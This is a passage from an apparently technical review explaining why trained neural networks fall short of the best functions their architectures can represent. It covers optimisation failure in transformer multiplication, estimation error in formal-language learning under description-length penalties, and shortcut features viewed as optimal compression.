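The network was a transformer with two layers, each with four attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one. Bai and colleagues trained it from random weights on 80,800 solved problems, using the standard language-model loss, which is low when the network assigns a high probability to each correct next symbol. The trained network got only about 1% of products entirely right, on both training and new problems, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. Its accuracy levelled off after 13 passes through the data and was the same after 60.

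They then trained the same architecture on the same problems using the method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). At first, every training example included written working between the problem and the answer. For 8331 × 5015, the working lists 41,655 for the units digit of the second number, 83,310 for the tens, 0 for the hundreds and 41,655,000 for the thousands, with running totals. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more symbols from the start of the working, until none was left. From then on, the network trained on the same task and loss as in the standard run. It reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 new problems.

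This architecture can therefore multiply four-digit numbers with the right weights, and standard training falls about 99 percentage points short.

The result concerns small networks that have to answer without intermediate steps, so it doesn't limit current AI systems, which can write out their working or use a calculator. Even small transformers do well when they can write out their steps. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained one to do so, and it reached 100% on four-digit multiplication after 13,000 training steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that without the content of its written steps, a transformer can do no better than the best circuit of fixed depth, whatever its training. On some tasks, such a circuit does no better than chance. This limit can't explain the failure on four-digit multiplication,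 because the same architecture succeeded without written steps.

### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units. Long multiplication finds digit $c_k$ of the product from a column total $t_k$:

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{t_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here $r_k$ is the carry into the next column. For 8331 × 5015, the columns are:

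| Digit of the product | Pairwise products | Their sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×5, 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5, 3×1, 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5, 3×1, 3×0, 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1, 3×0, 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0, 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
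| Ten millions | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The units digit depends on one pairwise product. The thousands digit depends on the four in its own column and, through the carry, on six more. The first digit of the answer depends on all 16, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it. For example, if the two numbers are close to 8,000 and 5,000, the answer is close to 40 million and probably starts with a 4.

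Rough estimates don't work for the middle digits. If a network computed a column perfectly but left out one product of two random digits, it would get the column's digit right only when that product ended in 0, which happens 27% of the time. As with parity, a network gains little from computing most of the terms unless it computes all of them.

### Inside the network that succeeded

Bai and colleagues looked for the column total $t_k$ inside both networks by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal values that estimates $t_k$ as closely as possible. The probe was much more accurate on the successful network. They also changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the scores for each output digit. The scores for the middle digits of the answer responded properly to the lower digits of the factors only in the successful network.

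In the first layer of the successful network, each head reads just two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position in the sequence. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the products it needs from those positions. To write the hundreds digit, for example, they read the positions where the first layer stored $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, as well as others that hold the products needed for the carry. The failed network has no such structure.

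The two networks also represent digits differently. In the last layer of the successful network, a combination of a few waves, including $\cos(2\pi n/10)$, $\cos(2\pi n/5)$ and $(-1)^n$, describes each digit $n$ almost perfectly. The last of these separates even digits from odd ones. Plotted in three dimensions, the ten digits form the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal face and the odd digits on the other. Waves suit the task because only the last digit of the total matters, and a wave that repeats every ten units has the same value at 9, 19 and 49. Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the failed network.

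A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Satariyan and colleagues tested for use more directly in a six-layer transformer that had learned most of the task. They replaced the internal state at the position just before the thousands digit with the state from another problem that had the same sum of products in that column but a different carry. When made after the fifth layer, this swap changed the output to the digit implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. The state might hold the column total instead of the carry alone, but either way the network was using the result of earlier columns.

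### Where standard training stops

In the standard run, the losses for the units, the tens and the first digit of the answer dropped to near zero almost immediately, and the loss for the hundreds digit did so later. After that, only the other four digits, from the thousands to the millions, still produced a gradient, but their losses stayed flat and never came close to zero.

Training stopped short of a better function that the network can hold. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Loss curves alone can't prove this, and a much longer run might have suddenly succeeded, as on parity.

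A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer failed in the same way. It got about 1% of products and 80% of digits right, and its losses on the middle digits also stayed flat.

What did help was an extra training target. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer of the original network and trained it to predict the column totals. In the example above, these are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. The full loss was

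$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=0}^{7} (\hat t_k - t_k)^2$$

where $\hat t_k$ is the predicted total and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term, which they averaged over the two heads. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without ever training on written working. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it continued inwards and learned the hundred-thousands digit last.

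### A failure of search

Of the cases so far, this is the clearest candidate for a shortfall caused by optimisation. Approximation error can't explain it, because the same architecture succeeded. Estimation error can't either, because the failed network got almost all of its training problems wrong. The better solution also performs better on the training distribution, not only after a change of distribution.

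The standard loss does not explain the failure either. The successful network finished its training on that loss and still multiplied correctly, whereas some objectives would have moved it away from a perfect solution. The auxiliary loss therefore helped gradient descent reach a solution that already had a lower original loss. In the flipped-bit experiments, by contrast, the original loss was slightly lower for the wrong function.

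More capacity did not help in this experiment, but it can help with different training data. Deng and colleagues list results for three models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, trained to answer directly on a mix of shorter and longer arithmetic problems. The models' accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 80% to 95% as size increased.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, found that success depended on easy examples. They increased the share of problems whose second factor had only one non-zero digit. With this mix and answers written units digit first, accuracy on five-digit multiplication was 0% with one layer, 33.6% with two, 97.4% with four and 99.9% with 12.

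Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, also trained on numbers of different lengths. That was not enough until they padded the shorter numbers with zeros, so that every digit always had the same position, and reversed the answers. A network the size of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 120 million weights, then learned to multiply numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly. The following results are all for networks that answer without written working:

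| Study | Length of both factors | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with it | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 5 digits | 1% | 100% | zero-padding and reversed answers |
| Qiu and colleagues | 5 digits | 8.7% | 99.9% | more easy problems |
| Deng and colleagues | 9 digits | 0% | 99% | written working, removed in stages |

In the first two studies, ordinary gradient descent found the solution without intermediate targets. The easy problems probably play the same role as the short terms in a staircase function. So gradient descent can learn multiplication, and the shortfall comes from combining it with a particular training set.

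Training can fail when the working is removed in stages. Deng and colleagues found that on seven-digit numbers, training failed when they deleted 16 symbols per pass instead of eight. On nine-digit numbers, one of two runs that differed only in their random seed also failed. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the method some theoretical support. It proves that a simplified transformer can learn parity efficiently when the intermediate steps are removed in stages, and that training with imprecise gradients cannot do so without those steps. The proof relies on an attention pattern designed around the structure of the problem.

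### Does the difficulty come from how the numbers are written?

Small changes in format can greatly affect accuracy. When Satariyan and colleagues trained their six-layer transformer on a million problems, putting a space between digits raised its best accuracy from 1% to 89%. They suggest that each space gives the network a position where it can work out the next digit without also representing the previous one. But the spaces also give it more positions for computation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. They also ran the version without spaces only once.

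Bai and colleagues blame the failure on long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the sequence. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, makes a stronger objection, arguing that those distances come from writing the numbers in a line. Long multiplication on paper combines only neighbouring digits.

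Wei therefore places two binary numbers on a two-dimensional grid, with one cell for the product of each pair of bits. At every step, values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds up the products that belong to the same bit of the answer. A cell in that column with value $v$ keeps $v \bmod 2$ and passes $\lfloor v/2 \rfloor$ to the next cell as a carry. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours.

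Wei used a neural cellular automaton to learn this rule. This is a small network that repeatedly updates every cell in the same way. It had 321 parameters and trained on numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied every test pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

The grid only partly explains this success. It already contains all the pairwise products, which the transformer had to compute. The automaton also trained on the correct next grid after every step, so it had intermediate targets much like those in the auxiliary loss. And it can take more steps for longer numbers, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. When Wei gave a transformer with 6,625 parameters the same grids and training, it learned the individual steps perfectly but failed on larger grids when it had to apply them repeatedly. Wei, who tested only binary numbers, accepts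 that the layout and the architecture have to fit each other.

The objection does show that a hypothesis class depends on how the input reaches the network and how many times the network runs, as well as on the layers and their widths. All of these must be fixed before we can ask which function in the class is best. For a two-layer transformer that reads four-digit numbers in a line, the best function multiplies correctly, so the 99-point shortfall remains. Wei's argument may explain why gradient descent has trouble finding that function. The same transformer probably can't represent multiplication of thousand-digit numbers. Its errors there would be approximation error, and fixing them would require a different class.

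## Hand-built perfect networks that training moves away from

In the multiplication experiments, the better solution had a lower loss, but gradient descent failed to reach it. Researchers can check whether search is always the cause of such failures by skipping it: they give a network the best possible weights and then train it further. If the objective is lowest at the best solution, the network should stay there.

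Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) examined the loss around one hand-built perfect network in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started training from several such networks in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. Both studies used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, because researchers can calculate the correct probability of each next symbol.

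### A network that counts

In the simplest of these languages, each string is a run of a's followed by an equal run of b's, such as aaabbb. A random process generates the a's, stopping with probability 0.3 before each one, and then adds the same number of b's. The network reads one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. After an a, the correct probabilities are 70% for another a and 30% for a b. Once the b's begin, the next symbol is certain, but predicting it requires knowing whether any a's are still unmatched.

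Lan and colleagues set the weights of an LSTM with three memory cells by hand. One cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, so it holds the number of unmatched a's. Large weights keep the LSTM's gates, which control what it stores and forgets, fully open so the count doesn't decay. After a b, the output layer uses only this cell, predicting another b if the count is above zero and the end of the string if it is zero. The other two cells hold a constant 1, which the network uses at the start and during the run of a's. The network's predictions are correct for runs of any length, so the architecture adds no approximation error.

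They also trained LSTMs of the same size from random weights, using 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one had trained on runs of up to 21 and was correct up to 72. At 73, it began to predict the end one symbol too early.

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, worked out how exact the weights have to be. They studied a single ReLU unit that reads brackets and checks whether they match. Its value after each symbol is

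$$h_t = \max(0,\; U h_{t-1} + a) \;\text{ for "(",} \qquad h_t = \max(0,\; U h_{t-1} + b) \;\text{ for ")"}$$

They proved that the unit counts exactly only if $U = 1$, $a > 0$ and $b = -a$. With $U = 0.999$, it would keep 95% of a count over 50 symbols but only 37% over 1,000, so the error would hardly show on short training strings. When they started training from exact weights, the weights moved away from those values. With squared-error loss, average accuracy on strings of 1,000 symbols fell from 100% to 1.2%.

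### Why the usual loss favours a worse network

Let $p$ be the true probability of each string, $\hat p$ its frequency in the training sample, and $q$ the probability that the network gives it. The cross-entropy losses per string are

$$\text{training loss} = H(\hat p) + D(\hat p \,\|\, q), \qquad \text{expected loss} = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H$ does not depend on the network, and $D$, the number of extra bits needed when using the wrong probabilities, is zero only when the two distributions match. The perfect network has $q = p$, which minimises the expected loss. But the training loss is lowest when $q = \hat p$, and $\hat p$ differs from $p$ by chance in a finite sample.

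For example, suppose the training strings contain 1,000 points where a run of a's could stop, and runs stop at 320 of them instead of the expected 300. A network that predicts 32% saves 1.4 bits on this sample compared with one that predicts the correct 30%. On 1,000 new points, it would lose 1.3 bits on average.

Strings missing from the sample create a larger problem. Any probability the network gives them raises its training loss, so training favours giving them zero probability. If the network does this and one of them appears in new data, its loss on that data is infinite.

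This is estimation error, and a better optimiser would make it worse by bringing the network closer to $\hat p$. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, the best network trained without a penalty or early stopping had a slightly lower training loss than the perfect network, 0.357 against 0.358. The trained network was 65.0% accurate on the predictable parts of long test strings, while the best network with early stopping reached 77.3%. Because $\hat p$ approaches $p$ as the sample grows, Lan and colleagues' argument that more data would not solve the problem is too strong for the plain loss.

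The bracket-counting unit must have failed for a different reason, because its labels involve no chance. Its loss also rewards confidence, and the brackets balance at only about 5% of positions in the training strings. A count that runs slightly high makes the network more confident at the other positions, which probably lowers the loss more than the small errors at the balanced positions raise it. The trained weights did tend to deviate toward a high count.

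### Penalties on weight size and on information

The usual protection against overfitting is a penalty on the weights. L1 regularisation adds the sum of their absolute values to the loss, and L2 adds the sum of their squares, each multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. Both treat a small weight as a simple one. Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives an extreme counterexample, a single weight between 0 and 1 whose digits store the whole of *War and Peace*. Conversely, the hand-built LSTM is simple, but its gates need weights of 127 and 254, so both penalties rank it far below the trained networks.

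Description length instead counts the information in the weights. Both teams write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator in bits. In this code, 0.1 (1/10) takes 13 bits, while 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) takes 57 even though it is smaller. The objective is again the total message length for the model plus the data.

In the example above, suppose the network stored the stopping probability directly as a weight. Changing it from 3/10 to 8/25 would add 6 bits to the description and save only 1.4 bits on the data, so the correct value would stay. With ten times as much data and the same 32% frequency, the change would save 14 bits, more than the 6 it adds, but by then the sample would be strong evidence against a true probability of 30%.

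A general argument also supports this kind of penalty. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most $2^k$ predictors can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer, so few short ones could fit a sample by luck.

### Three experiments that start from perfect networks

Abudy and colleagues used six languages. Two consist of equal runs of letters, one with two letters and the other with three. Two consist of matched brackets, one with a single kind of bracket and the other with two. The last two are nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a toy version of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they had a recurrent network that matched its true distribution.

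Their first experiment used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best scores. It could change the weights, the units and the connections. The table shows how far the test loss of the selected network was above the theoretical optimum:

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty, but a cap on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs, two letters | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
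| Equal runs, three letters | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The negative value is possible because the test set leaves out very long strings.)

Most of the large gaps, including the 13.0%, 11.4% and 39.4%, were originally infinite because the networks gave zero probability to something that can occur. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with $10^{-10}$, which limits the loss from each such error to about 33 bits. A smaller replacement value would have made these percentages larger.

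Description length did best on every language, but the comparison favoured it because four of the six perfect networks came from earlier searches that minimised description length. The researchers built the other two by hand, and the search cut their descriptions by more than half.

It also selected a worse network over a perfect one on strings with two kinds of bracket. The selected network takes 327 bits to describe, while the shortest perfect network found in the experiments takes 490. The worse network saves 163 bits and adds only 9 bits to the encoded training data, so its total is shorter on that sample. It would take a larger sample for the perfect network to have the shorter total.

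In the second experiment, the genetic algorithm started only with copies of the perfect network and could change only weights and biases. The gap on equal runs of two letters shrank to 0.2% or less under every objective, so the 13.0% gap in the first experiment depended on changes to the architecture. On toy English, keeping the architecture fixed did not help. The gap was 38.4% without a penalty, 39.3% with L2 and 12.7% with L1, compared with 0.8% under description length.

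The third experiment used gradient descent. It left out description length, which changes in jumps and so has no usable slope. It also covered only the three languages for which the researchers had perfect networks with differentiable activation functions. These are the test losses above the optimum:

| Language | Before training | After training, no penalty | After training, L1 | After training, L2 |
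|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs, two letters | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Equal runs, three letters | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every run moved away from the perfect network. The loss rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points without a penalty, and by more with one. In five of the six runs with a penalty, the fit to the training strings also got worse, so the penalty, rather than overfitting, pulled those networks away from the right weights. Abudy and colleagues set the penalty's strength to 1, and a weaker penalty would presumably pull less.

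Gradient descent therefore remains untested on the three languages where the second experiment found the largest gaps. All six tasks are also very small. The perfect network for equal runs of two letters takes only 139 bits to describe, and toy English has one noun and three verbs. Nobody can write down the perfect network for real English, so this method can't be applied to a large language model.

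### Simple by one measure, complex by another

In the first experiment, the network selected with the L2 penalty for equal runs of two letters scored 2.92 on the L2 measure, compared with 15.00 for the perfect network, so it is much simpler by that measure. But it takes 600 bits to describe, more than four times as many as the perfect network. The network selected without a penalty takes 430 bits.

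A training procedure can be biased towards simplicity by one measure, such as small weights or smooth functions, and still return a network that is too complex by another, such as description length. Description length matters on these tasks because a counter that is nearly exact still fails on long strings.

The difference is even larger after gradient descent. For equal runs of two letters, training without a penalty increased the network's description from 274 bits to 5,524. Much of this increase comes from the encoding, in which a weight of 1 takes 7 bits but 0.998, or 499/500, takes 39. Gradient descent moves many weights by small amounts like this, and rounding them might undo much of the increase. But the usual loss doesn't favour exactly 1 over 0.998 unless the training strings are long enough for the difference to matter.

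### Does gradient descent succeed only because it optimises imperfectly?

Gradient descent works so well on other tasks that its success is puzzling if perfect solutions do not minimise the usual objectives. Abudy and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it optimises imperfectly and so never reaches the flawed minimum. The benefit of early stopping in the LSTM experiments fits this explanation, as does the earlier result that networks trained on noisy sine waves did best before they had fitted the noise.

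But full optimisation can also succeed. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) studies linear recurrent networks that must output a fixed multiple of the latest input and ignore everything before it. Some weights do this perfectly on training sequences but fail on longer ones. For example, a network with $d$ memory cells can pass each input around a ring, so that it returns to the output $d$ steps later. If the training sequences have at most $d$ steps, this mistake never affects the training loss.

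They proved that gradient descent avoids such solutions if it starts from suitably symmetric weights and reaches the minimum loss. In their experiments, it also avoided them from ordinary starting weights. Gradient descent succeeds here because of which minimum it reaches, so imperfect optimisation can't be the only explanation. However, their analysis assumes unlimited data, and the correct solution is one of the minima, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would keep a perfect network if a finite sample made that network look slightly worse than its neighbours.

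Success on counting tasks also depends on the length of the test strings. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports that gradient-trained LSTMs with one hidden unit matched brackets perfectly on strings well beyond their training lengths. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) tested much longer strings and found that normal training did not produce exact counting.

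Even with a better objective, training must still find weights that minimise it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a smooth version of description length that gradient descent can use on transformers. They tested it on parity, with test strings longer than any in training. Starting from hand-built weights, the network ended with a description of about 870 bits and classified every test string correctly. Starting from random weights, training with the same objective ended at 2.8 million bits and 60.4% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for the usual loss. The networks trained from random weights also fitted all the training strings, but gradient descent never got near the much shorter solution, which scores better on the new objective.

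## Coloured digits and growing training sets: shortcuts as optimal compression

In the formal-language experiments, researchers had to add description length to the objective, and gradient descent still had trouble minimising it. Marty and colleagues propose that ordinary training already selects features as a compressor would. If so, a network relies on whichever feature gives the shortest total message, and that feature should change at a predictable point as the training set grows.

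### When a better feature pays for itself

The optimal model again minimises $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$, the bits needed to describe model $p$ plus the excess bits used to encode $N$ labels with it. Each model's total is a straight line when plotted against $N$. The line for a simple model starts low and rises steeply, while the line for an accurate one starts high and stays nearly flat.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which a network has to sort into "under five" and "five or more". Each image belongs to one of two environments and can carry three features:

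- The digit's shape determines the label, except that the researchers flip a chosen share of the labels.
- In one environment, red digits have the label "five or more" and green ones "under five". In the other, the colours are the other way round.
- The watermark is a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment has its own bank of random patterns.

The watermark reveals the environment, and therefore how to read the colour, but alone it carries no information about the label. To use the watermark, a network has to memorise every pattern in both banks.

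In the first scenario, 75% of the images come from one environment, and there are no flipped labels or watermarks. In the second, the environments are equally common, 15% of the labels are flipped, and each bank holds 50 patterns. Colour alone is then useless, but colour and watermark together predict even the flipped labels, because the researchers colour the digits after flipping. The best possible results follow from the design:

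| Scenario | Rule | Accuracy on the training distribution | Bits wasted per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shortcut | colour | 75% | 0.81 |
| | digit shape | 100% | 0 |
| Watermark | digit shape | 85% | 0.61 |
| | colour and watermark | 100% | 0 |

To see when the preference should switch, suppose that the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe and the digit rule takes 2,000. These two costs are invented, but the waste per label comes from the table:

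| Training examples | Total for colour | Total for digit shape |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 426 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 2,440 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 8,133 bits | 2,000 bits |

The switch comes at $1{,}980 / 0.81$, or about 2,440 examples. If colour were right 90% of the time, it would waste only 0.47 bits per label and remain the better choice up to about 4,200 examples. In the watermark scenario, if the rule that uses colour and watermark took 20,000 bits, it would overtake the digit rule at about 29,500 examples.

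### Estimating the cost of a model

A real network doesn't come with a description length, and listing its weights gives a number that is far too large. In an example from *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), sending the 60,000 training labels of MNIST without a model takes 199,000 bits, while the weights of one network, at 32 bits each, take more than 8.6 million.

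They showed that prequential coding does much better. The sender and the receiver both start with the images, the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender transmits a few labels, and both train the network on them. The sender then encodes the next batch of labels using the network's predictions, both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats until every label has been sent. The receiver ends up with the labels and a trained network identical to the sender's, without being sent any weights. For MNIST, the whole message took 4,100 bits, and the final network was 99.5% accurate on new images.

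That total pays for both the labels and the network. To estimate the network's share, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost with the final network:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the first $i-1$ examples. Suppose a network's loss is 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 900 and 0.1 bits from then on. The excess over the final loss is $100 \times 0.9 + 900 \times 0.4 = 450$ bits. A network that needed ten times as many examples to reach each stage would have an excess of 4,500 bits. By this measure, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

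To measure the description length of each candidate rule, they trained networks on images in which they had shuffled all features but the rule's own, so that only that one could help predict the label. They measured how many extra bits each rule needs per label on ordinary test images. The candidates also included networks trained on fewer examples, which have shorter descriptions but predict less well.

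### Predicted and observed switches

They then trained new networks on the unshuffled images, using training sets of many sizes. All the networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and were trained with AdamW until the loss stopped improving. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They also built test sets in which only one feature predicted the label. The observed switch is the training-set size at which shuffling the new feature starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

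In the first scenario, networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit. In the second, reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then fell as networks trained on more data relied on the watermark instead. More data therefore reduced reliance on colour, a simple shortcut, but increased reliance on the watermark, a complicated one.

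Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise in the features and different numbers of watermark patterns. Across all these settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. A high correlation alone would still allow every prediction to be too late by the same factor, but the points also lay close to the line where the two are equal. Noisier shortcuts lost out sooner, as the formula requires. Larger watermark banks should delay the switch, because they raise the cost of the watermark rule without changing its accuracy. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the main text and the formula agree on a delay.)

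The theory predicts an abrupt switch from one feature to the other, but the networks switched gradually. Near the switching point, a mixture of the two features may give a shorter message than either alone, but the list of candidates included no mixtures.

### A shortfall that more data removes

A network that relies on colour in the first scenario is up to 25 percentage points worse than the best function its architecture can represent. More data closes most of this gap without changing the architecture, optimiser or loss, which suggests estimation error. Marty and colleagues call even memorisation the rational solution when there are too few examples to justify describing any structured model. By the same reasoning, the shortcut can also be rational, and the resulting shortfall is at least partly due to limited data.

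The same arithmetic gives another possible explanation for an earlier result. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, networks kept using a linear feature that was 95% accurate, although they could learn the perfect slab features from the same number of examples when the linear feature was removed. The linear feature is uninformative in 10% of examples, so relying on it wastes only 0.1 bits per label, whereas guessing wastes a full bit. When the linear feature is present, the slab rule therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples to save more bits than it takes to describe. The training set may have been large enough for the networks to learn the slabs alone, but too small for switching to them to shorten the total description. Marty and colleagues did not test that dataset, but if this explanation is right, the shortfall of 5 to 6 points was also estimation error.

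In the watermark scenario, which network is better depends on the distribution. A network that uses the digit is 15 points short on the training distribution. More data removes that shortfall but makes the network depend on patterns that may not exist elsewhere. In a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks, it could no longer interpret the colours, while the digit rule would work as before. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can act as regularisation. This would require knowing roughly how much data makes the network switch away from the digit rule, and that rule also becomes less accurate with fewer examples.

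### Measuring simplicity by ease of learning

The theory's main weakness is that it explains which features a network uses by a description length measured on the same kind of network. If a feature counts as "simple" because the network learns it from few examples, we should expect the network to use simple features when examples are few. In the experiments on feature availability, by contrast, researchers fixed a feature's amplitude before training. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) even uses description length to measure a learner's inductive bias, which description length is supposed to explain here.

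The account still makes testable predictions. Marty and colleagues measured each feature's description length with the other features shuffled, then predicted what would happen when the features competed. The prediction could have failed if, for example, gradient starvation had kept the networks relying on colour long after the digit rule began to give the shorter total description. The results matched the prediction, which shows that learning speed on separate features predicts the outcome of competition between them, at least on these images. They don't show that the networks find descriptions that are short by any measure independent of the learner.

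Parity shows how far apart the two can be. Specifying which four of 30 input bits are relevant takes about 15 bits, plus a few more for the parity rule itself. But a network that guessed on its first 10,000 examples and was perfect afterwards would be estimated to need 10,000 bits.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, make the dependence on the learner precise. They prove that, on average, a close relative of the prequential estimate is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights in a particular code. The training procedure defines this code, which gives short descriptions to the weights that the procedure often produces. The proof also needs a condition that can fail when a network underfits or memorises its training data. Marty and colleagues expect memorisation at the smallest training-set sizes, so the guarantee may not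 hold there.

The prequential figure has other problems as an estimate of the shortest description. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) say it is not rigorous, partly because it is the difference between two upper bounds and so need not be an upper bound itself. They compared it with requential coding, in which a student network learns from examples generated by a teacher network, and the message only has to encode the differences between their predictions. Requential coding produces an actual code for the student. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger, although the two methods ranked datasets similarly.

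That affects whether the networks' switch away from colour can be called optimal. If every rule in the invented example took only a quarter as many bits to describe as estimated, the best compressor would stop using colour after 610 examples instead of 2,440. Finzi and colleagues did not study coloured digits, so the real factor there is unknown. But if it is similar, networks that switch where the prequential estimate predicts keep using the shortcut for longer than the data require, and part of the shortfall would come from the learner.

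The estimate also compares each network with its own final loss, so anything the network never learns adds nothing to it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar quantity and shows that measuring from the lowest loss in the hypothesis class would add exactly $N$ times the per-example gap between the network's final loss and that lowest loss.

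With small training sets, the error can go in the opposite direction, because overfitted networks make confident mistakes that lengthen the message. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted new CIFAR-10 labels better than guessing after 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 before its total message was shorter than one sent without a model.

### Other learners and other features

The benchmark combines real handwriting with artificial colours and watermarks that are easy to separate. In real data, features overlap, and several may each partly predict the label. Marty and colleagues also used only one small architecture, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

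Lovering, Jha and colleagues tested a related prediction on language in an earlier study, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). They trained five language models to recognise grammatical sentences. In the initial training examples, a superficial cue, such as a singular noun before the verb, always accompanied correct grammar. The researchers then added ungrammatical sentences that contained the cue, and recorded the smallest share of these counterexamples that made a model follow the grammar almost perfectly. They used prequential coding to measure how hard each feature, the cue or the grammar, was to extract.

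The easier the grammatical feature was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. Over 20 pairs of features, the rank correlations ranged from −0.50 to −0.82. This fits the compression account, since each counterexample makes relying on the cue a less efficient way to compress the data. But Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples and did not measure when models switch features as the training set grows. They too measured difficulty with the models whose behaviour they wanted to predict, and they note that they have not shown a causal relationship.

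Their models had already trained on large amounts of text, which can make a complex feature easier to learn. Marty and colleagues likewise expect pretraining to make the robust rule easier to learn, so that a network adopts it with fewer examples. How much data is "too little" therefore depends on what the network has already learned. The learning method also matters. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* compared 37 text features and found that the ones a language model relied on when fully retrained were only weakly related to the ones a linear classifier relied on when given the model's internal values.

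Paren's parity features are a harder test of the compression account. In one experiment, the input contained an 8-bit feature that was 85% predictive and a second feature whose length and predictivity varied. With 80,000 or more examples, both transformers and fully connected networks learned to use the better feature, as the account predicts.

In another experiment, five short features each predicted the label 60% of the time, and one longer feature predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted their training data but usually failed to learn the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits. Paren then supplied new examples at every step. The fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse, even with 100,000 training steps. With unlimited data, the length of a model's description no longer matters, so an optimal compressor would choose the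 perfect feature. The formula has no term for the number of training steps, and it assumes that the learner can find the model that gives the shortest message. These transformers did not find it, so more data alone was not enough for them to learn the perfect feature.

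## Transformers that first generalise and then memorise

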